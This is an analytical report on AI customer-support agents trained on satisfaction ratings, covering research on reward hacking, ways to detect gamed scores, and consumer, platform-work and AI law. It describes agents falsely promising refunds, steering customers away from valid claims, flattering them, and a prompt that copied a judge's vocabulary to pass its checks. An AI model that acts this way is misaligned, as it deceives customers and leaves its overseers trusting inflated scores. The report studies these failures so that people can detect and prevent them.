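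The closest parallel to Composer's broken tool calls would be a rule about which chats count towards training. Suppose a company leaves out chats that the agent transfers to a human, on the grounds that the final rating reflects someone else's work. An agent trained on the remaining ratings could improve its average by transferring every customer who seems likely to be unhappy. If the company instead counted those ratings against the agent, the agent might keep customers who needed a human.

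Some of the evidence applies less well to delivery platforms. Meta's biggest gains in hearts came from companionship and role-play, but someone asking about a missing dessert probably wants a refund more than companionship. A delivery complaint also involves facts that a company can check, such as whether the refund went through, so it is more like Composer's edits than a conversation about loneliness. However, Composer's users can run the code before they respond, while a delivery customer may rate the chat before a promised refund is due.

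## Detecting a gamed score and designing a better target

A delivery company can check much of what its customers rate. Its payment system records whether a promised refund went out, and the courier's phone records when the bag arrived. If a support agent's ratings rise while these records show worse service, the company has reason to suspect that the agent is gaming its score. The comparison only works with measures the agent can't easily influence, which rules out a "resolved" label that the agent itself applies when closing the chat.

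### Measures that don't depend on the rating

If a customer contacts support again about the same order within a week, the first chat probably didn't solve the problem. But repeat contacts also fall when an agent persuades customers to give up, so the company should compare the repeat-contact rate with refund records.

Surveys are more reliable once the customer knows the outcome. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes a way of training advice chatbots, argues that immediate feedback can reward a chatbot for manipulating what people expect to happen. Its method collects feedback only after simulating the results of the advice, such as whether a product has the features the buyer wanted. A delivery company can wait for the real outcome. If refunds take five days, it can send the survey on day seven, when customers know whether the money came, although fewer may answer.

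The survey should go to a random sample of customers, including those who never rate, but many will still ignore it. When Airbnb offered a $25 coupon for reviews, it got them for only 37% of the stays the offer covered, according to Fradkin and Holtz. Suppose the company surveys 400 random customers who complained, and 192 of the 240 who reply say that support solved the problem. That is 80% of the replies, but the true share of all 400 could be anywhere from 192 / 400 = 48%, if support solved the problem for none of the 160 who didn't reply, to 352 / 400 = 88%, if it did so for all of them. Checking the records of those 160 customers would narrow the range.

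Auditors can also read the conversations. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, used a language model to estimate customer satisfaction from the text of 8,880 support sessions at a large consumer-goods company. Customers had rated only about 6% of the sessions. The model's estimates averaged 3.62 out of 5 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the rest. The size of this gap is uncertain because Hong and Potteiger could check the estimates against real ratings only for the rated sessions. Their company, Dimension Labs, also has a commercial interest in this kind of analysis.

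The model's mistakes matter for anyone hoping to automate audits. Hong and Potteiger read 83 sessions where the model's predicted rating differed from the customer's by at least two points. The prediction was too high in 39 of them, and in 23 of those the assistant was fluent and polite but left the task partly undone. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, got general guidance instead, and gave one star where the model had predicted four. In the other 44 sessions, the prediction was too low. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 29 of these, yet the customer usually gave a high rating, often for a courteous handoff.

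Unhappy customers were also hard to detect in a larger study, *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), which used a model to estimate satisfaction in 70,450 support chats at a fundraising platform. The estimates matched customers' ratings better than a measure of their tone did, but they caught only 31% of the chats that customers had rated 3 or lower. Chat length isn't a safe guide either. In the simulated complaints of *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), weak agents tended to lose customers early, but an agent could also keep someone talking for many turns without getting closer to a solution.

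Auditors should therefore check the records to see whether the agent did what it promised, rather than rely on how happy the customer seemed. They can also plant cases where they already know the truth. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes test items whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so a system that gives that answer may have seen the answer key. A delivery company could place a test order, leave out the dessert and switch off the agent's refund tool. If the agent then says it has refunded the dessert, the company knows that is false without asking a customer.

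### When ratings rise and fixes fall

Imagine that a company replaces its support agent. Over the next month, the average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.5, while the share of problems that the records show as fixed within a week falls from 76% to 67%. This looks like gaming, but the fall could have at least two causes:

| | Easy complaints fixed | Hard complaints fixed | Fixed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
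| Old agent | 680 of 800 (85%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 760 |
| New agent, if complaints got harder | 510 of 600 (85%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 670 |
| New agent, if it is worse | 600 of 800 (75%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 670 |

Complaints may have become harder, perhaps because the app added a refund button for missing items and more of the remaining chats are about disputed charges. In that case, the new agent is exactly as good as the old one. Ratings may have risen because the new agent answers faster, or because fewer unhappy customers now see the rating request.

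Sorting complaints by type would help separate the two explanations. An A/B test of the two agents would be better, because both would get a similar mix of complaints.

If the new agent gets higher ratings but fixes fewer problems in a randomised test, it may be deceiving customers, or it may just be friendlier and have less authority to issue refunds. The most direct check is to take the chats that earned five stars without a confirmed fix and compare the agent's promises with what happened. If false promises are more common than under the old agent, the higher ratings are at least partly gamed. If the agent mostly admitted that it couldn't help, customers may just have appreciated its honesty.

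### More demanding answers

Changing the words on the rating form is one way to get a better target. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested this on the same freelance marketplace where Filippas and colleagues had measured rating inflation. For 90 days in 2018, clients who finished a job saw an extra private question about the freelancer, and the platform randomly assigned them to different versions of it. One version used numbers from 0 to 5, and another used the labels "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!"

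On the numeric scale, 80.6% of answers were the top mark, compared with at most 35.8% on any verbal scale. Two randomly chosen answers would both be top marks about 65% of the time on the numeric scale (0.806²), but at most 13% of the time on a verbal one. Garg and Johari's explanation is that giving five stars for ordinary work doesn't feel dishonest, because that is what five stars has come to mean, whereas calling an ordinary translator the best possible freelancer feels more like a lie.

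The verbal answers also predicted rehiring better than the numeric ones. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to hire that person again during the trial, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave the top numeric mark. Telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score barely changed the average, which went from 3.76 to 3.78.

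A new scale can still inflate. Average answers didn't noticeably rise during the trial, but answers from clients who rated often crept up, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. The trial also kept answers private, and Filippas and colleagues had found that previously private scores on this marketplace began to rise once they were shown on profiles. If couriers needed "Phenomenal" to keep their jobs, they would soon ask customers for it. A demanding scale may also suit deliveries less well than translations, since a courier who does everything right may have few chances to be phenomenal.

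### Giving some customers more weight

A company can instead keep its stars and give more weight to customers whose ratings tell it more. Suppose 80% of orders go well. Ana gives five stars to 98% of her good orders and 90% of her bad ones, while Ben gives five stars to 80% of his good orders and 20% of his bad ones. If Ana gives five stars, the chance that her order went well is

(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 81%

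which is barely more than the company knew already. If Ben gives five stars, the chance is 94%.

Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, found some support for this idea in Yelp ratings. They took 3,146 restaurants with more than 200 ratings each and used samples of 20 ratings from habitually harsh raters, and 20 from generous ones, to predict whether a restaurant's overall score was 3.5, 4 or 4.5 stars. For restaurants at 4.5 stars, predictions from the harsh raters were correct 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the generous ones. At 3.5 stars the figures were 56% and 52%, and at 4 stars there was little difference.

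However, the test measured accuracy against the restaurant's average Yelp score, so it shows that harsh raters are better at predicting the crowd's opinion, which is not the same as judging the food well. A delivery company could weight each customer's ratings by how well their past ratings matched its records of late or incomplete orders.

Weighting has risks of its own. If an AI support agent can detect that Ben's rating counts for more than Ana's, it is rewarded for helping Ben first. Giving more weight to harsh customers' ratings would also amplify any prejudice they have against particular couriers. New customers have no history, so the company would have to guess how much weight to give their ratings.

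### Separating the courier's faults from the restaurant's

Even a customer who rates carefully may blame a worker for something outside the worker's control. In *Reputation Agent*, Toxtli, Richmond-Fuller and Savage (2020) tested software that detects reviews that seem to do this and prompts the customer to reconsider. They trained it on real reviews that people had sorted into fair and unfair.

They then asked 480 people to imagine a bad experience on Uber, Grubhub or the freelance site Upwork and review the worker. In the Grubhub scenario, the courier delivers lunch on time, but the meal contains an ingredient the customer asked the restaurant to leave out, and a guest has an allergic reaction. In the Uber scenario, heavy traffic makes the passenger miss a meeting. With an ordinary text box, only 10% of the Uber reviews were fair to the driver, compared with up to 70% when the software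 prompted reviewers. Across the three platforms, reviewers corrected 67.1% of the initially unfair reviews.

Of those who refused, 36% wanted time to calm down first, 21% felt that changing the review would be dishonest, and 13% wanted to warn people. Another 25% thought the worker should have done more, for example by knowing the roads well enough to avoid the traffic. This last objection can be reasonable, because the software uses the platform's own policy to decide what a worker controls, and a platform could write that policy to suit itself.

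The researchers had also told participants everything that had happened, whereas a real customer with a missing dessert often can't tell whether the restaurant forgot it or the courier dropped it. A prompt that merely discourages low ratings would be another way to game the score. It would be safer to let customers attribute the problem to the courier, the restaurant, the app or "not sure", and to keep every low rating in the company's overall figures.

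### Several rewards and hard constraints

Better ratings still leave a trained agent free to tell customers what they want to hear. One remedy is to add a second reward for fixes that the records confirm:

reward = (1 − w) × satisfaction + w × confirmed fix

Suppose an agent that can't issue refunds has two options. A false promise earns 0.9 for satisfaction and 0 for the fix. Transferring the customer to a human who does issue the refund earns 0.4 for satisfaction, because of the wait, and 1 for the fix. The transfer earns more if

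0.4(1 − w) + w > 0.9(1 − w)

which means that w must be above one-third. But when nobody can fix the problem, honesty and lying both earn 0 for the fix. If the lie gets a better rating, it wins at every weight below 1.

A hard constraint closes this gap by removing the option. For example, the software could block any message that confirms a refund until the payment system has issued one. Wahi points out that such controls work whether the company improves its agent by training it, rewriting its instructions or choosing among its drafts.

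But a constraint prevents only the behaviour it covers. An agent that can't confirm a refund could still say that refunds are usually quick, or blame the courier. Meituan's voucher penalty protected the company's budget but not the restaurants its agent blamed. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false confirmations, their booking chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking.

Adding more language-model judges doesn't guarantee independent assessments either, because they may share a bias towards long answers or familiar phrases. Wahi reports a case in which a rewritten prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of answers whose reasoning passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system got no better at identifying defects.

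### Limits on how far training can go

A company can also stop an agent from pursuing a flawed reward too far. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model trained on those scores kept apologising until training collapsed.

The most common limit is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

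predicted reward − β × drift

Drift measures how much the model's probability of giving each possible reply has changed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model usually learns from the starting model's replies, so it is most accurate on similar replies. The size of β is a compromise because a strong penalty stops the model from improving much on a poor starting point, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward's mistakes, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

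Wahi derives how much protection a limit on drift provides. If predicted satisfaction and service value both run from 0 to 1, and the drift is at most d on a standard scale called KL divergence, then the average amount by which the reward overrates the replies can grow by no more than

2 × √(d / 2)

When d = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. When d = 0.5, the limit is 1, the full width of the scale, so it guarantees very little.

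Even a small drift from the starting model can do harm if the reward overrates a bad reply that the model already gives often. In Wahi's worked example with five possible replies, the starting model's average service value is 0.31. If the reward overrates two rare, poor replies, stronger optimisation first raises service value to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. If the reward instead overrates a bad reply that is already the most common, service value falls from the start.

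The same problem can arise without any training. Suppose software drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. One draft in 200 contains a false promise, which always scores best. With n drafts, the chance of sending a false promise is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

or about 8% for 16 drafts and 39% for 100. A cap on the number of drafts would reduce the risk, but the reward would still favour lying.

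The drift penalty limits the damage without repairing the reward, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge". Meta's cap on CharacterFlywheel's predicted win rate was a rougher limit of the same kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits with changes to the reward itself, since neither is enough alone. Limits also restrict how much good a system can do, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests updating the reward with continuing feedback instead.

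### Measures kept out of training

To know when to stop training, a company needs a measure that the training doesn't use, because predicted ratings can keep rising after service starts to get worse. It could train on ratings and use confirmed refunds and random audits only for evaluation.

Managers can spoil a withheld measure just by choosing between versions with it. Suppose they test 20 versions of an agent, all of which really fix 70% of problems, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, so the winner will appear to fix about

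70 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 73.7%

Testing the winner again on new customers would expose this error. Repeated selection causes a harder problem, because it makes the audit a target even though nobody has trained the agent on it. If the audit covers only refunds, managers who always keep the version with the best audit result will gradually favour agents that handle refunds well and neglect everything else.

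Wahi recommends keeping a final set of cases that nobody has used to choose a version or decide when to stop. The test should also differ from the training reward in a way that would expose the flaw the company is looking for. Chats with new customers can show whether an agent has only learned to handle familiar cases, but they won't reveal the judge's blind spots if the same judge scores them. The drawback is that the company has to pay for information and then mostly avoid acting on it, because once it does act, it needs a new measure.

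### What customers know and a judge doesn't

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) suggests that a company would lose useful information if it responded to flawed ratings by ignoring customers and letting a language model judge every chat. The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions, mainly about software and mathematics, and had a model plant four kinds of error in them. One kind left out a crucial detail so that, for example, a command for deleting inactive accounts would delete every account.

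Two models, the one that had planted the errors and a smaller one, then tried to improve the faulty answers. Each tried with and without simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained, leaving out complaints that reflected only personal preferences.

| Test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
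|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Vague feedback also helped. When told only that something was wrong, the larger model fixed 3.4 percentage points more of the planted errors, and the smaller model fixed 10.3 points more. A one-star rating without a comment gives about as much information.

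Next, a strong language model compared the two revised answers without seeing the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. For the larger model's revisions, the judging model chose that answer in only 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints. It seemed to favour better style over corrections, and models were worse at judging errors they couldn't fix on their own.

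The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. In the real conversations, an answer counted as fixed if a language model judged that it addressed the complaint, even though the user might have been mistaken. Human checkers agreed with that model only slightly more than chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used the feedback to revise answers, not to train a model. Still, their main point applies readily to deliveries, because a judge can't tell from a polite, well-written chat whether the dessert was in the bag.

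### When customers' thanks teach the wrong lesson

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when a model does train on customers' reactions. The study gave small language models 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. It included 127 of these runs, some lasting a year, and all the users were simulated.

In the first setting, an online shop, users knew whether the model had bought the right thing. Models trained on attempts that had really succeeded improved from about 13 points out of 100 to 63 in two weeks. Models that judged their own work reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second.

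Kongsilp also built a separate model to read users' reactions. One version often scored politeness as approval. It gave full marks when a shopper who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. Three of its five runs trained on such failures on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 points.

The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It counted only 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%, and four of its five runs had 53 to 60 points after two weeks. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were wrong. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models that used true outcomes, but Kongsilp didn't establish whether this caused the decline.

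Learning from reactions worked worst when users couldn't see the result. In a customer-service setting, the model changed bookings and orders in a database while customers saw only the conversation. Customers sincerely thanked it even when it had failed, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger of the two models completed fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its success rate, to 13%, so misleading thanks can't explain the whole decline. With three runs of each kind of training, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

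These models were tiny by current standards, and in the shop they learned little except to complete a purchase. Kongsilp also designed the shop's users, and built the more careful reader after seeing how they fooled the earlier one. The customer-service test is more independent because its simulated customers came from an existing benchmark.

The difference between the two settings suggests that a delivery company can learn straight away from what customers say about a cold curry, because they know whether it was cold. Customers can't know during a chat whether a refund will arrive, so the company should wait until its records confirm the refund before treating their thanks as evidence of success. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, checking the records would have reduced the larger model's 232 lessons to the 47 real successes, or about one every two days in each run. That is very little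 to learn from, but a platform that handles thousands of complaints a day could discard four in five lessons and still have plenty.

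## What consumer, labour and AI law can reach

A company that never compares its ratings with its refund records may be gaming its score without knowing it. Whether it is also breaking the law depends mostly on how it uses the ratings. Consumer law applies when customers see a misleading score or when a support agent deceives somebody. In extreme cases, the EU's AI Act also applies to the agent's deception. Labour and data-protection law apply when a platform manages couriers by their scores. Many of these rules are new, and regulators have barely begun to enforce them.

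### Misleading stars in Britain

The closest legal case concerns Just Eat, a food-delivery platform with 19 million customers in the UK. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, began investigating whether the company's rating system had inflated the star ratings of certain restaurants and grocers. The CMA's case page, *Just Eat* (2026), records no finding against the company and doesn't explain how the system might have inflated the ratings.

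The CMA announced investigations of four other companies at the same time in *Fake and misleading reviews*. It is examining whether the car marketplace Autotrader failed to publish one-star reviews that the review company Feefo had moderated, and left them out of its star ratings. It is also examining whether the fresh pasta company Pasta Evangelists offered discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps without disclosing this, and whether the funeral company Dignity asked its own staff for positive reviews. Just Eat said it was working with the CMA to keep its ratings clear and transparent, according to LBC's *Just Eat and Autotrader among five firms under investigation over online reviews*. Feefo said it was confident it complied with the law, and the other three said they were cooperating.

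Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned practices including fake reviews, paid-for reviews without a clear label, hiding negative reviews, and star ratings that give an inaccurate picture. The CMA doesn't have to prove that a banned practice changed anyone's decision. It can rule without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover.

The CMA had planned an update on the five investigations for September 2026. On 14 October, its head of consumer protection, Emma Cochrane, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that all five were continuing and that another update would follow "in the coming months". By then the CMA had settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025. Pricing cases may be easier to prove. An investigator can find a hidden fee by going through the checkout, but the CMA needs a platform's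 records of every rating, and of how it combined them, to show that the platform inflated its star ratings.

It also has to decide what the star ratings should have been. When the Asian platform that Aziz and colleagues studied raised its displayed ratings, the higher figures were closer to what customers had given. A platform that displays the true average of over-generous ratings is probably safe under the British rules, even if nearly every restaurant has 4.8 stars. The rules target companies that distort customers' opinions, and can do little about customers who have become less demanding.

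### Fake and paid-for reviews in the United States and the EU

The American equivalent is the Consumer Review Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced since October 2024. As Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* explains, it bans fake reviews and any reward that depends on whether the review is positive or negative. A driver who pays passengers $5 for five stars would risk breaking the rule, while a coupon for any honest review, like Airbnb's, doesn't break this part of it. Labelling makes less difference than in Britain, because disclosing an offer for positive reviews doesn't make it lawful.

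In December 2025 the FTC warned ten unnamed companies that they might be violating its Consumer Review Rule. According to Mondaq's *FTC Warns Companies Of Potential Violations Of The Consumer Review Rule*, they had five days to respond and faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, though the FTC had not determined that any of them had broken the rule. DLA Piper (2025) counted only one earlier case under the rule, against Growth Cave, which allegedly used testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for it.

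At least two more cases followed in 2026, both over alleged scams. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business in Illinois, of violating the rule and other laws. The company allegedly had no technicians of its own and used fake listings to look like a local firm, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

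The other case is against Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. According to The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026), the FTC alleges that the company paid people to write positive reviews. Some were rideshare drivers, who photographed the company's paperwork in different places to make it look as if the work had been done. The FTC says a federal court has halted the company's activities at the agency's request.

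Digital Forensics also allegedly sent unhappy customers to fake complaint sites, where their reviews would never appear, and gave refunds only to people who agreed not to criticise it. The FTC described this conduct as unlawful but brought no charge over it. The Legal 500 points out that the rule doesn't cover it, because the rule bans suppressing reviews only through threats, false accusations, or false claims that a website shows all or most of the reviews it has received. A delivery app that doesn't ask unhappy customers for a rating would be even harder to catch. The FTC can use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, but would have to show that the resulting average rating misled people.

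The rule has another gap that matters more for AI, because it defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a site or platform that displays reviews. A thumbs-up at the end of a support chat usually goes only to the company, which can filter it, pay for it and train on it without violating the rule.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has contained similar provisions since 2022. It bans companies from commissioning false reviews, misrepresenting real ones, or claiming that reviews come from actual customers without taking reasonable steps to check. Companies that display reviews must also tell customers whether and how they check that the reviewers are actual customers. These provisions, too, protect people who read reviews, so a courier who loses work because of an unfair private rating needs a different kind of law.

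### Removing a courier for a low rating

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) covers people who find work through delivery and ride-hailing apps. Most of its rules on software apply to the self-employed as well as to employees.

Suppose a courier's average falls to 4.19 on a platform with a minimum of 4.2. Under the directive, the platform must already have told the courier that it uses customer ratings to evaluate workers, and how much they count compared with the other main factors in its automated decisions. A human must make the decision to deactivate the account. The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the deactivation takes effect. The courier can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must reverse it or pay compensation.

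These rights could help correct some of the errors in ratings. A courier who sees the reasons for a decision can point out that three of the low ratings came from orders the restaurant had packed badly. But the directive doesn't limit how much weight ratings can carry or forbid platforms from requiring a minimum rating of 4.2, and the human reviewer may see little besides the rating. A reviewer who handles 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. The directive calls for enough trained staff with the authority to overrule the software, which should prevent the worst rubber-stamping, though courts will have to decide how much attention is enough.

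The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers, including whether those decisions treat people equally. These evaluations could reveal prejudice that no single rating shows. But the directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to infer workers' ethnic origin or migration status, which makes it harder to compare groups.

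Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), although several others had implemented parts. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) found in late November that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin can't yet use it against a platform.

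The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late to implement the directive. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a different law. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged countries to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

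### What Italy and China did earlier

In 2021, before the directive existed, Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million under the EU's general data-protection law and Italian rules. Foodinho gave each courier a score based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and couriers with higher scores could book shifts earlier. The authority found that Foodinho hadn't properly explained the system to couriers or made sure that its results were accurate. It ordered the company to prevent improper or discriminatory uses of the feedback.

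In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 couriers' data. Among other things, the authority objected to automated decisions that couriers had no proper way to contest and to location tracking outside working hours. This second fine suggests that the first had a limited effect. The new directive keeps data-protection authorities in charge of these matters and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

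Chinese regulators have intervened more directly in how delivery software sets its targets. In 2021 guidance, they told food-delivery platforms to relax couriers' deadlines and not hold them to the "strictest algorithm". If comparable deliveries take 25 to 45 minutes, for example, a platform shouldn't require every courier to finish in 25. Regulations that took effect in March 2022 require platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set hours, rewards and penalties.

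This approach could reduce the harm from a customer-satisfaction target that leaves out couriers' working conditions. But neither document specifies how much a customer's rating may count, and the word "improve" is hard to enforce. Sixth Tone's account of the Chagee barista also shows how much pressure reviews can put on workers outside delivery apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* raises the same problem about newer platform laws, under which two people may face similar automated control but have different protections because only one of them works through a platform.

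### The first international standard

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), the American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained.

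The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is weaker than the EU directive on the points that matter most for ratings:

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| What workers learn about the software | The main factors in its decisions and their relative importance | That the platform uses it, and how far it affects their work |
| Deactivation | A human must decide | Software may decide, but workers can ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement" |
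| Confidential information | Courts can order platforms to disclose it | Governments must protect commercially sensitive information |

The convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't be in force before June 2027. It will bind only countries that have ratified it. Privacy International's *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy* criticised the draft for doing too little about automated systems.

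### A false promise of a refund

Suppose an AI support agent tells a customer that the refund for a missing dessert is on its way when there is no refund. The agent learned during training that this message earns good ratings, and nobody at the company knows.

In Britain this is probably illegal. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Agents must give accurate answers about customers' rights and must not make those rights difficult to use. The false message misinforms customers about their rights and makes those rights harder to use, since a customer who believes it has no reason to claim the money again. When Meta launched a personal AI agent in the UK in November 2026, the CMA repeated that consumer protection rules apply to these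 products as they do to any other.

A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about claiming a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. American law would probably produce a similar result, because the FTC can act against a false statement that matters to customers without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

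The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is much harder to apply here. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

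The word "purposefully" does not necessarily excuse a company that never intended the lie, because the Act covers systems whose effect is to distort behaviour, as well as those with that objective. The Commission's guidelines on the ban mention systems that learn to manipulate because people's feedback during training could be gamed, which is almost the same problem as with a support agent trained on ratings.

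The harder requirement to meet is significant harm. Losing €6 for a dessert doesn't seem to qualify. If the agent did this to 100,000 customers, they would lose €600,000, and a regulator might argue that this harms a group of people. But it isn't clear that many small losses can be added together to count as significant harm. The ban would fit better if the agent, because customers rate reassurance highly, falsely told someone with a nut allergy that the kitchen had confirmed the dessert was safe.

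The false refund is already illegal under ordinary consumer law in many places, but it is hard to detect, and few people will sue over the price of a dessert. An agent that deceives only a few customers, like the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, would be even harder to catch.

### An agent that is merely charming

Suppose the agent truthfully says that it can't issue a refund, explains how to claim one, and apologises warmly. A customer who would have given a blunter agent three stars gives this one five. If the warmth didn't help solve the customer's problem, the company has a higher score for the same service.

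No rule described here forbids this, and it would be strange if one did, because customers often prefer a friendly conversation and may be right to count it as part of the service. The company has gamed its score only in that a manager might mistake the higher ratings for more solved problems. That mistake would hurt the company, or perhaps its investors, more than the customer.

An AI agent's charm becomes legally risky when it affects what the customer does next. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that an agent that steers or pushes consumers against their economic interests is likely to break British law, even if everything it writes is true. If the agent soothes a customer into dropping a valid claim without mentioning that a refund was available, the company may have misled the customer by omission. The booking chatbot that talked customers out of their trips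 instead of admitting that its tool had failed is a similar case.

There are also limits on AI pretending to be human. The CMA advises companies to disclose that a customer is talking to AI if this might affect the customer's decisions. The AI Act contains a general duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Meituan's complaints agent was instructed to pose as a member of staff, which would be hard to reconcile with either the CMA's advice or the AI Act.

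Much flattery therefore remains lawful. An agent could agree with an angry customer that the courier sounded careless, without saying anything false or costing the customer money. The customer would be satisfied, and consumer law would have no one to protect. If the platform then used the complaint against the courier, the Platform Work Directive would entitle the courier to the reasons for the decision and a review of it. A restaurant facing a similar complaint would have to rely on other law, because the directive protects only people who work through the platform.

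### Does any law govern the choice of reward?

None of these laws restricts which reward a company may use in training. A company can train its support agent with five-star ratings as the only reward, and it breaks the law only if the agent then does something unlawful or the company uses the scores unlawfully.

A few rules come close to regulating what a platform rewards its AI for. In its guidance, the CMA warns businesses that they may break the law if they don't take appropriate steps to train an AI agent to comply with it, and advises them to test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards. A company that trained its agent on customers' ratings and never checked whether promised refunds arrived would struggle to show that it had followed this advice. But the guidance leaves the choice of reward to the company.

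The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their safety. This ban covers only workers who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. A dispatch reward that ignored couriers' time might break this rule if couriers ended up racing between orders. The directive also requires platforms to tell couriers' representatives about major changes to such systems in advance and give them a chance to respond.

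It is less certain that couriers could find out what the reward was. The directive entitles them to know the "main parameters" that a system takes into account. But DoorDash's dispatch component, for example, uses its reward formula in training and not when it sets a multiplier. A platform could argue that the weights in that formula aren't parameters of the finished system. Couriers could reply that the weights determine how much their time counts, which is what the law was meant to reveal. A court could settle the matter by ordering the platform to disclose the formula as evidence.

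China's 2022 regulations come closest to regulating an algorithm's purpose. They forbid companies to set up algorithmic models that induce addiction or overspending in users. The ban wouldn't normally cover a reward based on ratings, but the same approach could in principle apply to a reward that encouraged deception.

There are good reasons to regulate conduct rather than rewards. The same reward can be harmless in a dispatcher and dangerous in a support agent, and a legal list of approved rewards would quickly go out of date. Looking at rewards could still help, because regulators have to detect bad conduct before they can punish it, and a trained agent may misbehave rarely, or only with customers who don't complain. An inspector who knew that a company trains on ratings taken before refunds are due would at least know where to look.

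### Proposals for disclosure and audits

Privacy International's *PI analysis of draft ILO Convention and Recommendation on the platform economy* proposes a public register of the automated systems that platforms use to manage workers. A register could show whether each system is trained on customers' ratings and how the platform uses the results. An audit would go further by checking a sample of decisions or conversations against the company's records.

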